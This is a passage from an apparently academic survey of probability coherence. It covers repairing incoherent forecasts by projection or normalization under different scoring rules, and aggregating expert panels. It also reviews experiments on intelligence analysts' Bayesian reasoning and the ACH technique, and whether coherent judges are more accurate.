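The same inequality holds if v is a set of correct probabilities instead of an outcome, because correct probabilities are coherent too. In the tribes problem, the answers .2, .3, .4 and .3 have an incoherence distance of .10, so their total squared error must be at least .01. Their total squared error against the base rates of .05, .20, .30 and .45 is .065. Repair reduces it to .055, about 85 percent of its original value.

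The bound gives only a minimum for the Brier penalty. Someone who is certain that A is true and "not A" is false has an incoherence distance of zero, but if A is false, their total Brier penalty is 2, the highest possible for two claims.

The benefit of repair depends on what caused the incoherence. In Costello and Watts' model of random misreading, an error rate of .10 produces average estimates of .14, .26, .34 and .46 for the tribes. Repair subtracts .05 from each, leaving .09, .21, .29 and .41, and the mean absolute error falls from .05 to .025. But all four repaired estimates are still too close to .25, the probability each tribe would have if all were equally common. Estimates with this bias can pass every coherence test, so removing it requires outside information, such as the error rate.

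### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the total penalty, so individual probabilities can get worse. Suppose the repair changes the probabilities of A and "not A" from .9 and .3 to .8 and .2, and A is true. The total squared error falls from .10 to .08. The error on "not A" falls from .09 to .04, but the error on A rises from .01 to .04. A decision-maker who cares only about A would have been better off with the original .9.

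Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to allow different scoring rules for different claims, so the repair can give more weight to the more important claim. If an error on A counts three times as much as an error on "not A", the nearest coherent probabilities are .85 for A and .15 for "not A". The guarantee then applies to the weighted total score, but the score on A alone can still get worse.

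The theorem does not apply to absolute error, because absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If an analyst gives each of three competing hypotheses a probability of .1, the repair raises each probability to one third. Whichever hypothesis is true, the total squared error falls from .83 to .67, but the total absolute error rises from 1.10 to 1.33.

No coherent forecast for three competing hypotheses can keep its total absolute error at 1.10 or less in every outcome. That error is twice the probability the forecast gives to the false hypotheses, so each hypothesis would need a probability of at least .45. The three would then sum to at least 1.35, but coherent probabilities must sum to 1. An analyst who gave all three hypotheses a probability of zero would have a total absolute error of 1, lower than the repaired forecast's in every outcome.

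Repair can also reduce or increase errors measured against correct probabilities. It removes the error if the three hypotheses are equally likely, but raises the total absolute error from .70 to .93 if their correct probabilities are .8, .1 and .1. Researchers who score analysts by mean absolute error therefore need experiments to find out whether repair helps.

The nearest coherent set can also be implausible. In the attack example, the repaired forecast gives .75 to an attack this month and .75 to an attack this year, which leaves no chance of a first attack later in the year. The forecaster never said that and probably does not believe it. This happens because, when a forecast breaks a rule that only sets a limit, the nearest coherent set lies exactly on that limit.

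### Subtracting or dividing

Many people would repair probabilities that sum to 1.20 by dividing each by 1.20, which is called normalization. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares this with projection, which replaces the probabilities with the nearest coherent set in Euclidean distance. For a partition, projection changes each probability by the same amount, as long as none becomes negative, while normalization preserves their ratios.

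Normalization changes .9 and .3 to .75 and .25. If A is true, the total squared error rises from .10 to .125, so normalization, unlike projection, is not guaranteed to improve the Brier score. If A is false, the total falls from 1.30 to 1.125, a much larger reduction than projection's .02. Normalization has a lower expected squared error than projection when the correct probability of A is below .775, so projection will not always beat other repairs, even though it is certain to beat the original forecast.

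Pettigrew shows that normalization also yields the nearest coherent set, but under a different measure, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule in which the penalty for assigning a claim probability x is x if the claim is false and x − 1 − ln x if it is true. Under that rule, normalization is certain to lower the total penalty. In the example, the reduction is about .018 whether A is true or false.

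The logarithmic score, another widely used proper rule, requires a different repair. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Hess and Levine show that for a partition, the matching repair shifts every probability's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount. It changes .9 and .3 to about .82 and .18.

A repair that improves the score under one scoring rule can make it far worse under another. Suppose an analyst gives three competing hypotheses probabilities of .90, .50 and .05. Subtracting .15 from each would make them sum to 1 but leave the third negative, so the nearest coherent set is .70, .30 and 0. If the third hypothesis is true, this repair lowers the total Brier penalty from 1.96 to 1.58 but raises the total logarithmic penalty from about 6 to infinity, because it assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 0. Normalization would have left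 the third hypothesis at about .03.

### Repairing the forecasts of a panel

A simple way to combine several experts' forecasts is to average their probabilities. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, point out that averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Experts often contradict themselves, and they may prefer to skip questions outside their field.

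Skipped questions can make an average incoherent even when every expert is coherent. An earlier paper by Predd's group gives the example of three judges who each answer two of three questions:

| Claim | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .75 | .60 | no answer | .675 | .675 |
| B | .20 | no answer | .00 | .10 | .15 |
| A and B | no answer | .40 | .00 | .20 | .15 |

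No judge breaks a rule, but the averages make "A and B" more probable than B alone. The last column shows the repair under the coherent approximation principle, which Osherson and Vardi proposed in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). The principle is to pool all the judges' answers and find the single coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the sum of squared differences from them. If every judge is coherent and answers the same questions, the result is the ordinary average.

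Under this principle, a judge who answers ten related questions has more influence than one who answers two, whether or not the first judge knows more. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) developed a weighted version in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that the existing proposals for combining the opinions of people who judge different claims all have undesirable features.

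When all the experts judge the same partition, one can repair their probabilities before or after averaging them. Pettigrew imagines two influenza experts, Amira and Benito. Amira gives a pandemic in a particular year a probability of .5 and its negation .1, while Benito gives them .2 and .6. If Amira's weight is .4 and Benito's is .6, projection gives a pandemic a combined probability of .46 in either order. Normalization gives .48 if the repair comes first and .44 if the averaging comes first. An agency that averages its analysts' probabilities and repairs them by normalization would therefore have to justify the order it chose.

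### Making the repair fast enough

Finding the nearest coherent set is easy for four tribes but can be very hard for a large panel. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1 to each of a long list of logically complicated statements. These probabilities are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and even checking that is a well-known hard problem.

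The direct method, quadratic programming, needs a variable for every true-or-false combination of the basic claims. Ten basic claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Osherson and Vardi used a faster approximate search, but it still took hours for panels of moderate size.

In 2006, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, took advantage of the fact that people usually judge simple combinations, such as "A and B". Their algorithm works as follows:

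1. Divide the claims into small overlapping groups, such as "A and B" together with A and B.
2. Replace the probabilities in one group with the nearest ones that are coherent within that group.
3. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated probabilities, until every group has had its turn.
4. Repeat the whole cycle until the numbers settle.

For example, if B has a probability of .60 and "A and B" has .80, and A's probability is high enough to need no change, the algorithm changes both to .70. Changing B may make another group that contains it incoherent, so the algorithm has to go through the groups again.

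Each step projects the probabilities onto a convex set that contains every possible outcome. No step can therefore increase the total Brier penalty, so a user can stop early without ending up with a higher total than at the start.

The repaired probabilities may still be incoherent. Suppose an analyst gives each of three suspects a probability of .5 of having planted a bomb, and gives each pair a probability of 0 of both having done it. The probabilities for any two suspects and for their joint guilt are coherent as a group, so the algorithm changes nothing. But if at most one of the three can be guilty, their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, and these sum to 1.5. Using larger groups would reveal the mistake but require more computation. Even when the repaired probabilities are coherent, they may not be the coherent set nearest to the analyst's original ones.

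### Results with real forecasts

Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing sets of forecasts. Business students at Rice University had judged the performance of ten stocks, and other Rice students had judged economic indicators. Basketball enthusiasts had forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners had judged local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 claims: 10 basic claims and 24 that combined two basic claims using "and", "or" and "not". The table shows average Brier scores.

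| Topic | People | As stated | Each person repaired | Panel average | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | .309 | .273 | .286 | .245 |
| Economy | 31 | .243 | .220 | .207 | .200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | .239 | .205 | .203 | .188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | .228 | .207 | .196 | .191 |
| Houston | 17 | .318 | .257 | .234 | .220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the score by 9 to 19 percent. The theorem already guaranteed that scores would fall, so the experiment's contribution is the size of the drop. The theorem also guaranteed that repairing the panel's forecasts together would beat the plain average, because the joint repair amounts to a projection of the averages. Answering .5 to every question scores .25, and the business students and the homeowners did worse than that both before and after individual repair.

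The faster algorithm repaired the stock panel's 1,598 forecasts in about 10 seconds on a computer from the early 2000s, with little loss of accuracy. For individual repair of the stock forecasts, it scored .273, compared with .272 for exact quadratic programming and .276 for Osherson and Vardi's slower method. Predd and colleagues (2008) describe the method's forecasting gains as "competitive" with those of other ways of combining experts.

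Predd and colleagues also calculated the "slope", the average probability people gave to true claims minus the average they gave to false ones. The theorem does not guarantee that repair will raise the slope, so this measure gives more independent evidence of whether repair helps. With individual repair, the slope rose in all five sets, for example from .064 to .109 for stocks and from .129 to .210 for Houston, so the repaired probabilities distinguished true claims from false ones better.

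Some of this improvement may come from the logical form of the claims. "A and B" is never true more often than "A or B", and people tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctions. Lowering those estimates would raise the slope even if the repair added no knowledge of stocks or house prices. Repairing the whole panel together gave a lower slope than individual repair in four of the five sets, and for the economic forecasts it left the slope at its original .153.

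## Coherence experiments with intelligence analysts

Predd and colleagues repaired forecasts made by students, basketball enthusiasts and homeowners. A few experiments have measured coherence in people who work in intelligence: 43 trainees in Canada, 50 analysts in Britain, and 62 analysts and officer cadets in the Netherlands. Two related experiments had non-analysts play the part of analysts. The researchers wanted to know how incoherent analysts' judgments are, and whether instruction, ACH or statistical repair improves them.

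### A short lesson in Bayes' theorem

In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, David Mandel gave 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school eight problems before a short lesson and eight matching problems right after. In each problem, a game-show contestant meets a stranger who belongs to either Group A or Group B, which are the same size. The contestant learns how common some attribute, such as smoking, is in each group and whether the stranger has it. The trainees gave the probability that the stranger belonged to Group A, then the probability for Group B, and finally chose one of the two groups.

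In one problem, 42 percent of Group A and 2 percent of Group B have an attribute that the stranger also has. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the stranger belongs to Group A is .42 / (.42 + .02) = .95. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers .42 for Group A and .02 for Group B, which sum to .44. Mandel chose the numbers so that this mistake would produce totals below 1 in half of the problems and above 1 in the other half.

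The lesson taught the trainees to turn percentages into counts of people and draw the counts as a tree. If each group has 100 members, 42 people in Group A and 2 in Group B have the attribute, so 42 of the 44 people with it belong to Group A. The lesson also covered the rule that the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses must sum to 100 percent.

The two probabilities summed to .91 on average before the lesson and .99 after it. The improvement came from the problems in which the inverse fallacy leads to low totals, where the average rose from .83 to .95. If every trainee had committed the fallacy every time, the average before the lesson would have been .62 in those problems and 1.38 in the others. The actual averages were .83 and .99, so the fallacy explains only part of the errors.

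Three trainees had answered fifty-fifty to most of the problems before the lesson. Among the rest, the share whose probabilities summed to 1 in all eight problems rose from 54 to 83 percent. Choices also became more coherent, as the share of trainees who always chose the group to which they had just given the higher probability rose from 53 to 83 percent.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Mandel tested the trainees immediately and asked the two complementary questions one after the other, which he describes as near-ideal conditions. A trainee's two answers may also have added up to 100 percent only because the trainee remembered that they should. The drop in the trainees' absolute errors is better evidence of learning. It occurred mostly for the more probable group, where the errors had been larger. Some Canadian intelligence courses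 have since adopted the lesson.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

ACH, unlike Mandel's lesson, does not teach analysts to calculate a probability. Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organization, who averaged 28 years of age and 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half took their scheduled ACH training first and then applied the method to the tribes problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and took the training afterwards.

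Besides the base rates, the analysts knew how common each of twelve attributes was in every tribe and which of those attributes the detained man had. To find the probability that he is a Conda, one first multiplies the base rate of .30 by the probability of each of the twelve pieces of evidence among the Conda. For example, he is under 40 and does not practise a religion, each of which has a probability of .90 in that tribe. Repeating this for the other three tribes gives four products, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities in the bottom row of this table.

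| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | .05 | .20 | .30 | .45 |
| Probability if all tribes were equally common | .36 | .16 | .33 | .15 |
| Probability given evidence and base rates | .08 | .15 | .46 | .31 |

The man is therefore most likely a Conda. An analyst who combined the evidence perfectly but ignored the base rates would pick the Acanda, the rarest tribe.

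The next table shows the analysts' average results.

| | Without ACH | With ACH | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the four tribes | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1 |
| Sum for hostile and friendly | .98 | .95 | 1 |
| Signed sum of additivity violations | .56 | .82 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, four tribes | .21 | .26 | 0 |

Both groups were badly incoherent about the four tribes but nearly coherent, on average, about the two-way question. Support theory and Costello and Watts' model of random misreading both predict this pattern, but under the misreading model, people would have to misread about 27 percent of cases to produce a total of 1.54 and about 39 percent to produce 1.77.

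The ACH group did worse in every row, but the evidence that ACH caused this is weak. The p-values for the differences in the four-tribe sum, the signed sum and the error were .13, .08 and .14, so none of these differences was significant at the usual .05 level. The signed sum is also the first row minus the second, so it adds little independent evidence. Mandel and colleagues also expressed the difference in accuracy as a 62 percent chance that a randomly chosen analyst from the ACH group had a larger error than one from the other group.

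ACH did help analysts rate how useful each piece of evidence was. The researchers compared these ratings with a statistical measure of how much each piece improves the chance of naming the right tribe, and the average correlation was .68 with ACH and .17 without it. But analysts who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate about the tribes in the ACH group (a correlation of −.10 with error), whereas they were more accurate in the other group (−.42). Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and wanted to see it replicated. They suggest that ACH leads analysts to work through the evidence one item at a time and then combines their ratings by a poor rule.

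### Repairing and averaging the analysts' answers

A total of 1.77 implies an average error of at least .77 / 4, or about .19. The ACH group's average error was .26, so most of it came from the inflated total. Coherentization, which removes that part of the error, lowered the mean absolute error across all 50 analysts from .23 to .15 and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. The theorem about repair did not guarantee this improvement, because it does not cover absolute error.

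Averaging the coherentized answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to .09, 61 percent below the original .23. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst and then a third each significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, but adding more did not.

Mandel and colleagues compared these results with random numbers between 0 and 1. The next table adds two sets of answers that anyone could give without looking at the evidence.

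| Answers for the four tribes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | .33 |
| Analysts, as stated | .23 |
| Random numbers, coherentized | .21 |
| Analysts, coherentized | .15 |
| .25 for every tribe | .135 |
| Analysts, normalized | .13 |
| The base rates, unchanged | .095 |
| Average of all 50 analysts, coherentized | .09 |

Averaging many sets of coherentized random numbers gives about .25 for every tribe and lowers their error from .21 to about .135. This reduction of roughly a third is nearly as large as the one averaging achieved for the analysts. Mandel and colleagues therefore warn against crediting most of the analysts' improvement to the wisdom of crowds. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and the correct answers in this problem were not far from it.

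The table also shows how little the analysts learned from the evidence. Answering .25 for every tribe is more accurate than the typical analyst's estimates, even after coherentization. Using only the base rates and ignoring all twelve pieces of evidence would have been about as accurate as the average of all 50 analysts.

A further check by the psychologist Jonathan Baron supports the same conclusion. Baron normalized each analyst's four answers and then reassigned them to the tribes in every possible order. The average error was .16 for the shuffled answers and .13 for the real ones, so the analysts' matching of numbers to tribes reduced the average error by only .03.

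The analysts did share some real information, but noise in their individual answers obscured it. On average, an analyst's ranking of the tribes correlated only weakly with the correct ranking (.29 with ACH and .24 without). The correlation rose steadily when the researchers averaged the answers of larger groups, but it did not rise when they averaged random numbers.

Normalization did slightly better than projection (.13 against .15). The experiment had only one set of correct probabilities, so it cannot show which method is better in general.

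Mandel and colleagues also tried coherence weighting, which gives more weight to the more coherent analysts. Each analyst's weight was

weight = e^(−5 × incoherence distance)

A perfectly coherent analyst gets a weight of 1, and one who answers .5 for every tribe gets .08. The weighted average did slightly worse than the unweighted average, although weighting had helped in earlier studies of general knowledge. Mandel and colleagues suggest that in those studies the coherent people also knew more of the answers. In the tribes problem, everyone had the same information, and coherentization may already have removed most of the error that weighting could have reduced.

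### What "accurate" meant in this experiment

In the tribes problem, analysts were accurate if their answers came close to .08, .15, .46 and .31, the results of applying Bayes' theorem. These numbers sum to 1, so any other total counted as error. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* notes more generally that perfectly accurate probabilities are necessarily coherent. The experiment therefore shows how much of the analysts' error was incoherence, but not whether coherent analysts are better at finding out facts.

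The correct answers also depend on the assumption that the twelve attributes are independent within each tribe. The problem gave the share of each tribe with each attribute, but not how often the attributes occur together. In every tribe, the share of people under 40 equals the share who practise no religion (10 percent of the Acanda and Bango, and 90 percent of the Conda and Dengo). If these are the same people, learning that a young man is not religious adds no information, so it should not be counted as separate evidence. Leaving it out changes the probabilities to .26 for the Acanda, .47 for the Bango, .16 for the Conda and .11 for the Dengo. The most likely tribe is then the Bango, and the man is probably friendly.

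Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require the attributes to be independent. They consider independence a reasonable assumption because they found no sign that the analysts had thought about dependence between the attributes. That makes the answer key a fair model of how the analysts understood the problem, but the accuracy scores, unlike the coherence scores, still depend on the assumption.

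### How the analysts reached their answers

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written reasoning of the same 50 analysts. ACH has no step for using base rates, and only 3 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used them, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. In their written conclusions, 9 of 25 analysts with ACH and 8 of 24 without it named the Conda as the most likely tribe, compared with about one in four expected from guessing.

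Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. In the other group, 20 of the 25 analysts reorganized the information on their own, and 14 drew the same kind of table that ACH uses. The experiment therefore compared ACH as analysts apply it in practice with methods that analysts improvised, some of which were much like ACH.

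Dhami and colleagues also checked whether each analyst's reasoning was consistent from one step to the next. In the ACH group, 16 of 25 analysts reached a conclusion that matched their own final table. In the other group, all 16 whose work allowed the comparison did. Consistent analysts were right more often. Of the 5 who applied one scoring rule to all the evidence, 4 correctly chose the Conda, compared with 9 of the 29 who did not. Of the 31 who combined the evidence in the same way for every tribe, 12 were right, compared with 2 of the 9 who did not. These results suggest a link between consistency and accuracy that did not result from the sum-to-1 rule, but only five analysts applied one scoring rule throughout.

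### Evidence that overlaps

Intelligence analysts risk double counting evidence when two reports come from the same informant. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a "factorized" version of Bayes' theorem, which breaks the calculation into separate parts. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Coherentization and averaging again greatly improved accuracy.

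In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report that mock analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap easier to see. ACH users rate each item separately, and the method includes no instruction to discount a repeated one.

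Averages of the participants' judgments were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap widened as the groups grew. One possible explanation is that ACH led many participants to make the same mistake, since averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions.

### Evidence of uncertain quality

In the earlier experiments, participants received exact percentages that they could trust. Karvetski and Mandel designed a more realistic test for 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel, who were not analysts. Each participant judged whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. For each suspect, a background check rated one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants each made a claim. The informants were graded with the system NATO uses, which rates a source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility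 from 1 to 6.

Before seeing the cases, participants translated these labels into probabilities. On average they gave .77 for "highly likely", .68 for "likely", .83 for an A1 informant (completely reliable and credible), .59 for a C3 informant (fairly reliable, possibly true) and .44 for an F3 informant (reliability unknown, possibly true). There was no answer key, so the researchers checked whether each person's later judgments followed from the probabilities that person had given.

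Karvetski and Mandel give the example of someone who translates "likely" as .75, F3 as .55 and A1 as .95. The background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says he is a gang member. The calculation takes two steps:

1. The F3 informant raises the probability of "street artist" from .75 to (.55 × .75) / (.55 × .75 + .45 × .25) = .79.
2. The A1 informant lowers it to (.05 × .79) / (.05 × .79 + .95 × .21) = .16.

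This person should therefore give "gang member" a probability of .84. Participants' answers were much more cautious. After normalization, they were .13 from .5 on average, compared with .33 for the calculated answers. Using ACH did not change how cautious participants were.

Some of that gap may come from how people use the ends of a scale. About 32 percent of participants gave at least one translation of 0 or 1, which the researchers changed to .0001 or .9999 so the formula would work. One clue of that strength makes the calculated answer nearly certain, though the participant may only have meant "very reliable". The average of .44 for an F3 informant is also odd because, taken literally, it makes the informant's claim weak evidence that the claim is false.

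The two probabilities for each suspect summed to more than 1. The excess averaged .13 in the cases with the weakest total evidence, .18 in the middle ones and .21 in the strongest. This counts against both support theory and Costello and Watts' model, which predict totals of 1 on average. ACH did not change the excess.

Each case had a mirror image that swapped the evidence for the two hypotheses, so a consistent person would swap the two answers. The average discrepancy was .22 with ACH and .18 without it, a small difference of borderline statistical significance (p = .051). This is close to a test of repeat reliability, and it does not support the belief that a structured method makes an analyst's judgments more repeatable. Participants also chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable only 74 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

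Another test covered only the ACH group. If a participant thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should favour neither hypothesis. Such claims still shifted the ACH ratings towards the hypothesis they named, about 30 percent as much as claims the participant considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three worthless informants might then offset one excellent one. The other group may have had the same bias, but the researchers did not collect such ratings from it.

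### Dutch analysts and officer cadets

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Each participant received four problems, each with two hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence. The evidence was laid out in a table like the one in ACH and already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.

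Only 8 percent of the Dutch participants gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent, as complementarity requires. The total was too high for 68 percent of participants and too low for 24 percent, and it missed 100 by an average of 15 percentage points. Such errors can therefore be common even with only two hypotheses. The British analysts' two-way totals averaged close to 100 percent, but similar errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in that average.

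The researchers designed the problems so that participants' choices showed how they used the evidence. About 66 percent weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence. Of the 61 people whose answers allowed the test, 83 percent changed their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. More coherent participants were no more likely than others to weigh both sides or to respond to changes in credibility. In a companion experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, coherence again predicted neither.

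These null results limit what an agency could learn from a coherence test. An analyst whose two probabilities sum to 100 may still look only at evidence that supports a favourite hypothesis, while someone whose probabilities sum to 115 may use evidence sensibly. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the more coherent participants would have given more accurate probabilities.

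### The case for structured techniques

Defenders of ACH can object that none of these tasks resembles real intelligence work. Analysts rarely receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages, and they have no truth serum like the one that made the man's answers reliable in the tribes problem. ACH is also meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. Mandel and colleagues reply that the analysts ranked the tribes no better with ACH than without it. They see no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to work on a harder one, where the evidence is vague and the hypotheses may overlap.

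This reply is reasonable for the parts of ACH that the experiments tested, rating the evidence and combining the ratings. It is weaker for the first step, listing the possible hypotheses, because the tribes problem supplied all four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 analysts identified them. Investigators of the Lockerbie bombing in early 1989 had no such list. If drawing up a table had made them consider Libya sooner, that could have mattered more than any error in their arithmetic, and none of these experiments could have detected that benefit.

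Other benefits claimed for structured methods have little to do with coherence. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they leave a record others can review and revise as events develop, and that they help commanders understand what analysts mean. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) reviews the evidence on ACH and describes it as mixed. Some studies found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in laypeople or helped participants judge which evidence was informative, as it did for the British analysts. Others found no reduction in bias, particularly among experienced participants.

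Two analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions, even with a written record. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who all consider five pieces of evidence mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and three pieces more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All three give A a score of −5. One analyst uses the rating −2 freely and gives B a score of −6, so she ranks A as more likely. Another gives B −5, which produces a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives B −3, so he ranks B as more likely. A reviewer could find the source of the disagreement in their tables, but ACH has no rule for resolving it.

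In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), David Mandel and Philip Tetlock want agencies to test techniques in rigorous experiments and then in daily work, because a method that succeeds in a forecasting tournament may fail on the job. They reject the common view that an imperfect technique is "better than nothing". The same standard applies to coherentization and averaging, whose large gains came from invented problems with known correct probabilities. To use either method, an agency would first have to persuade several analysts to assign probabilities to the same complete set of hypotheses.

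## Giving more weight to coherent judges

An agency that averages several analysts' probabilities can give some analysts more weight than others. Collins and colleagues point out that most ways of doing this rely on the analysts' past accuracy or on an extra test. Coherence weighting needs only two logically related judgments from each analyst, but it can improve accuracy only if coherent analysts tend to be more accurate.

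### Are coherent people more accurate?

George Wright and colleagues (1994) studied 35 university students who had forecast the quarter-finals, semi-finals and final of the 1989 Snooker World Championship. The researchers compared the students' probabilities for combinations of results with the values that followed from their simpler forecasts. They concluded that a person's coherence might not predict their accuracy.

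Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues re-examined this study in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*. The correlations between coherence and the number of correct predictions were .22, .39 and .39 for three kinds of combination, which is weak evidence against a link. With only 35 people, a true correlation of .30 would reach statistical significance about 40 percent of the time. However, Wright's group calculated both scores from the same forecasts, which can itself create a correlation. When Zhu and colleagues simulated students who answered at random, two of the three coherence measures still correlated with accuracy, at .19 and .24. The other measure did not, although it had a correlation of .39 among the real students.

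Tsai and Kirlik (2012) found that more coherent people predicted the winner of the 2011 Major League Baseball series more accurately. This is a narrow test, because anyone who favoured the winning team for a bad reason also scored well.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested people with a longer record. A research agency of the US intelligence community had sponsored four forecasting tournaments on world events, and each year the organizers named the most accurate 2 percent of participants "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary participants and undergraduates five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts are cracked. A screening device detects 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 of the 990 sound parts, so the probability that a flagged part is cracked is 9 / 19 = .47. The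 table shows the percentage of people who came within one point of the correct answer.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78 | 49 | 44 |
| Cookie jars | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| Engine parts | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Breast cancer test | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Die and urns | 34 | 13 | 5 |

Superforecasters did better than other people because more of them knew or applied Bayes' theorem. Those who got a problem wrong were generally as far off as other people who got it wrong. Superforecasters were also better at choosing the more informative of two medical tests, but not significantly better at choosing which evidence to collect in an espionage game.

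The groups compared here differed in many ways. Superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster and worked in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters in the study worked alone and had no training in probability. The study therefore does not show that the more coherent of two similar analysts will forecast better.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They recruited 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had, and 186 members of an online forum for professional players. Participants estimated how often various three-card combinations would occur in 1,000 deals. For example, three cards must include one, two or three suits, so the estimates for those three possibilities should sum to 1,000. Participants answered three such sets of questions about cards and three equivalent sets about coloured balls in an urn.

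Zhu and colleagues avoided the flaw in the snooker study by comparing each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. The six sets allowed 30 such comparisons for each group. More coherent people were significantly more accurate in 25 of the comparisons among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among experts. They were not significantly less accurate in any.

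Experience does not seem to explain the link, which appeared among novices too and hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how often people had played in the past year. Zhu and colleagues suspect that ability or motivation makes some people better at both. In their model, a person imagines N cases, counts the number M in which the event happens, and answers

estimate = (M + 1) / (N + 2)

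This formula pulls estimates towards .5, most strongly when N is small. When three mutually exclusive possibilities cover every outcome, their estimates sum on average to (N + 3) / (N + 2), which is 1.33 for someone who imagines one case and 1.08 for someone who imagines ten. Imagining more cases also brings each estimate closer to the truth, so coherence and accuracy improve together.

Poker favours such a link because the odds are fixed and players see the results within minutes. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that invalid probability judgments are common where experts lack relevant data or feedback about outcomes. Intelligence analysts often work without such data or feedback.

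### The objection that coherence is beside the point

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that coherence is not a universal standard of rationality. In their example, someone who gives a 99 percent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does has coherent beliefs, but acting on them would be disastrous. By one estimate, about 330,000 people died because a similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment. Someone who gives a 99.9 percent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does not is incoherent, but would have approved the treatment.

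Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. Much of their search concerned inconsistent choices, such as preferring lottery A to lottery B while asking a higher price for B. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether the reversals lost people money, and in those experiments people quickly learned to avoid the losses. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds. The researchers then asked about 1,000 specialists in judgment for examples of harmful incoherence. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved further scrutiny. They acknowledge that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless.

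Zhu and colleagues rely for evidence on accuracy on Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who questioned 125 academics, almost all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. According to Zhu and colleagues, the information in the survey implied that the probability of cancer given a positive test should be half the probability of a positive test given cancer. Answers of .40 and .80 meet this condition, as do .05 and .10. Economists who were more consistent were no more accurate, and the most consistent one had the least accurate beliefs.

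Zhu and colleagues reply that the survey was unlikely to detect a link. Their model predicts a correlation of only .09 for these questions, and a correlation that small would be statistically significant in 21 percent of surveys this size. This weakens the null result but does little to support weighting, because an agency would gain little from a correlation of .09 even if it were sure the correlation was real.

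Another reply is that, as Predd and colleagues proved, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the truth is. For the person who gives 99.9 and 1 percent in the AIDS example, that alternative is 99.45 and 0.55 percent. Incoherence therefore reduces this person's accuracy, though far less than a false belief would. But the theorem only compares a forecast with its own coherent alternative, so it does not imply that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones.

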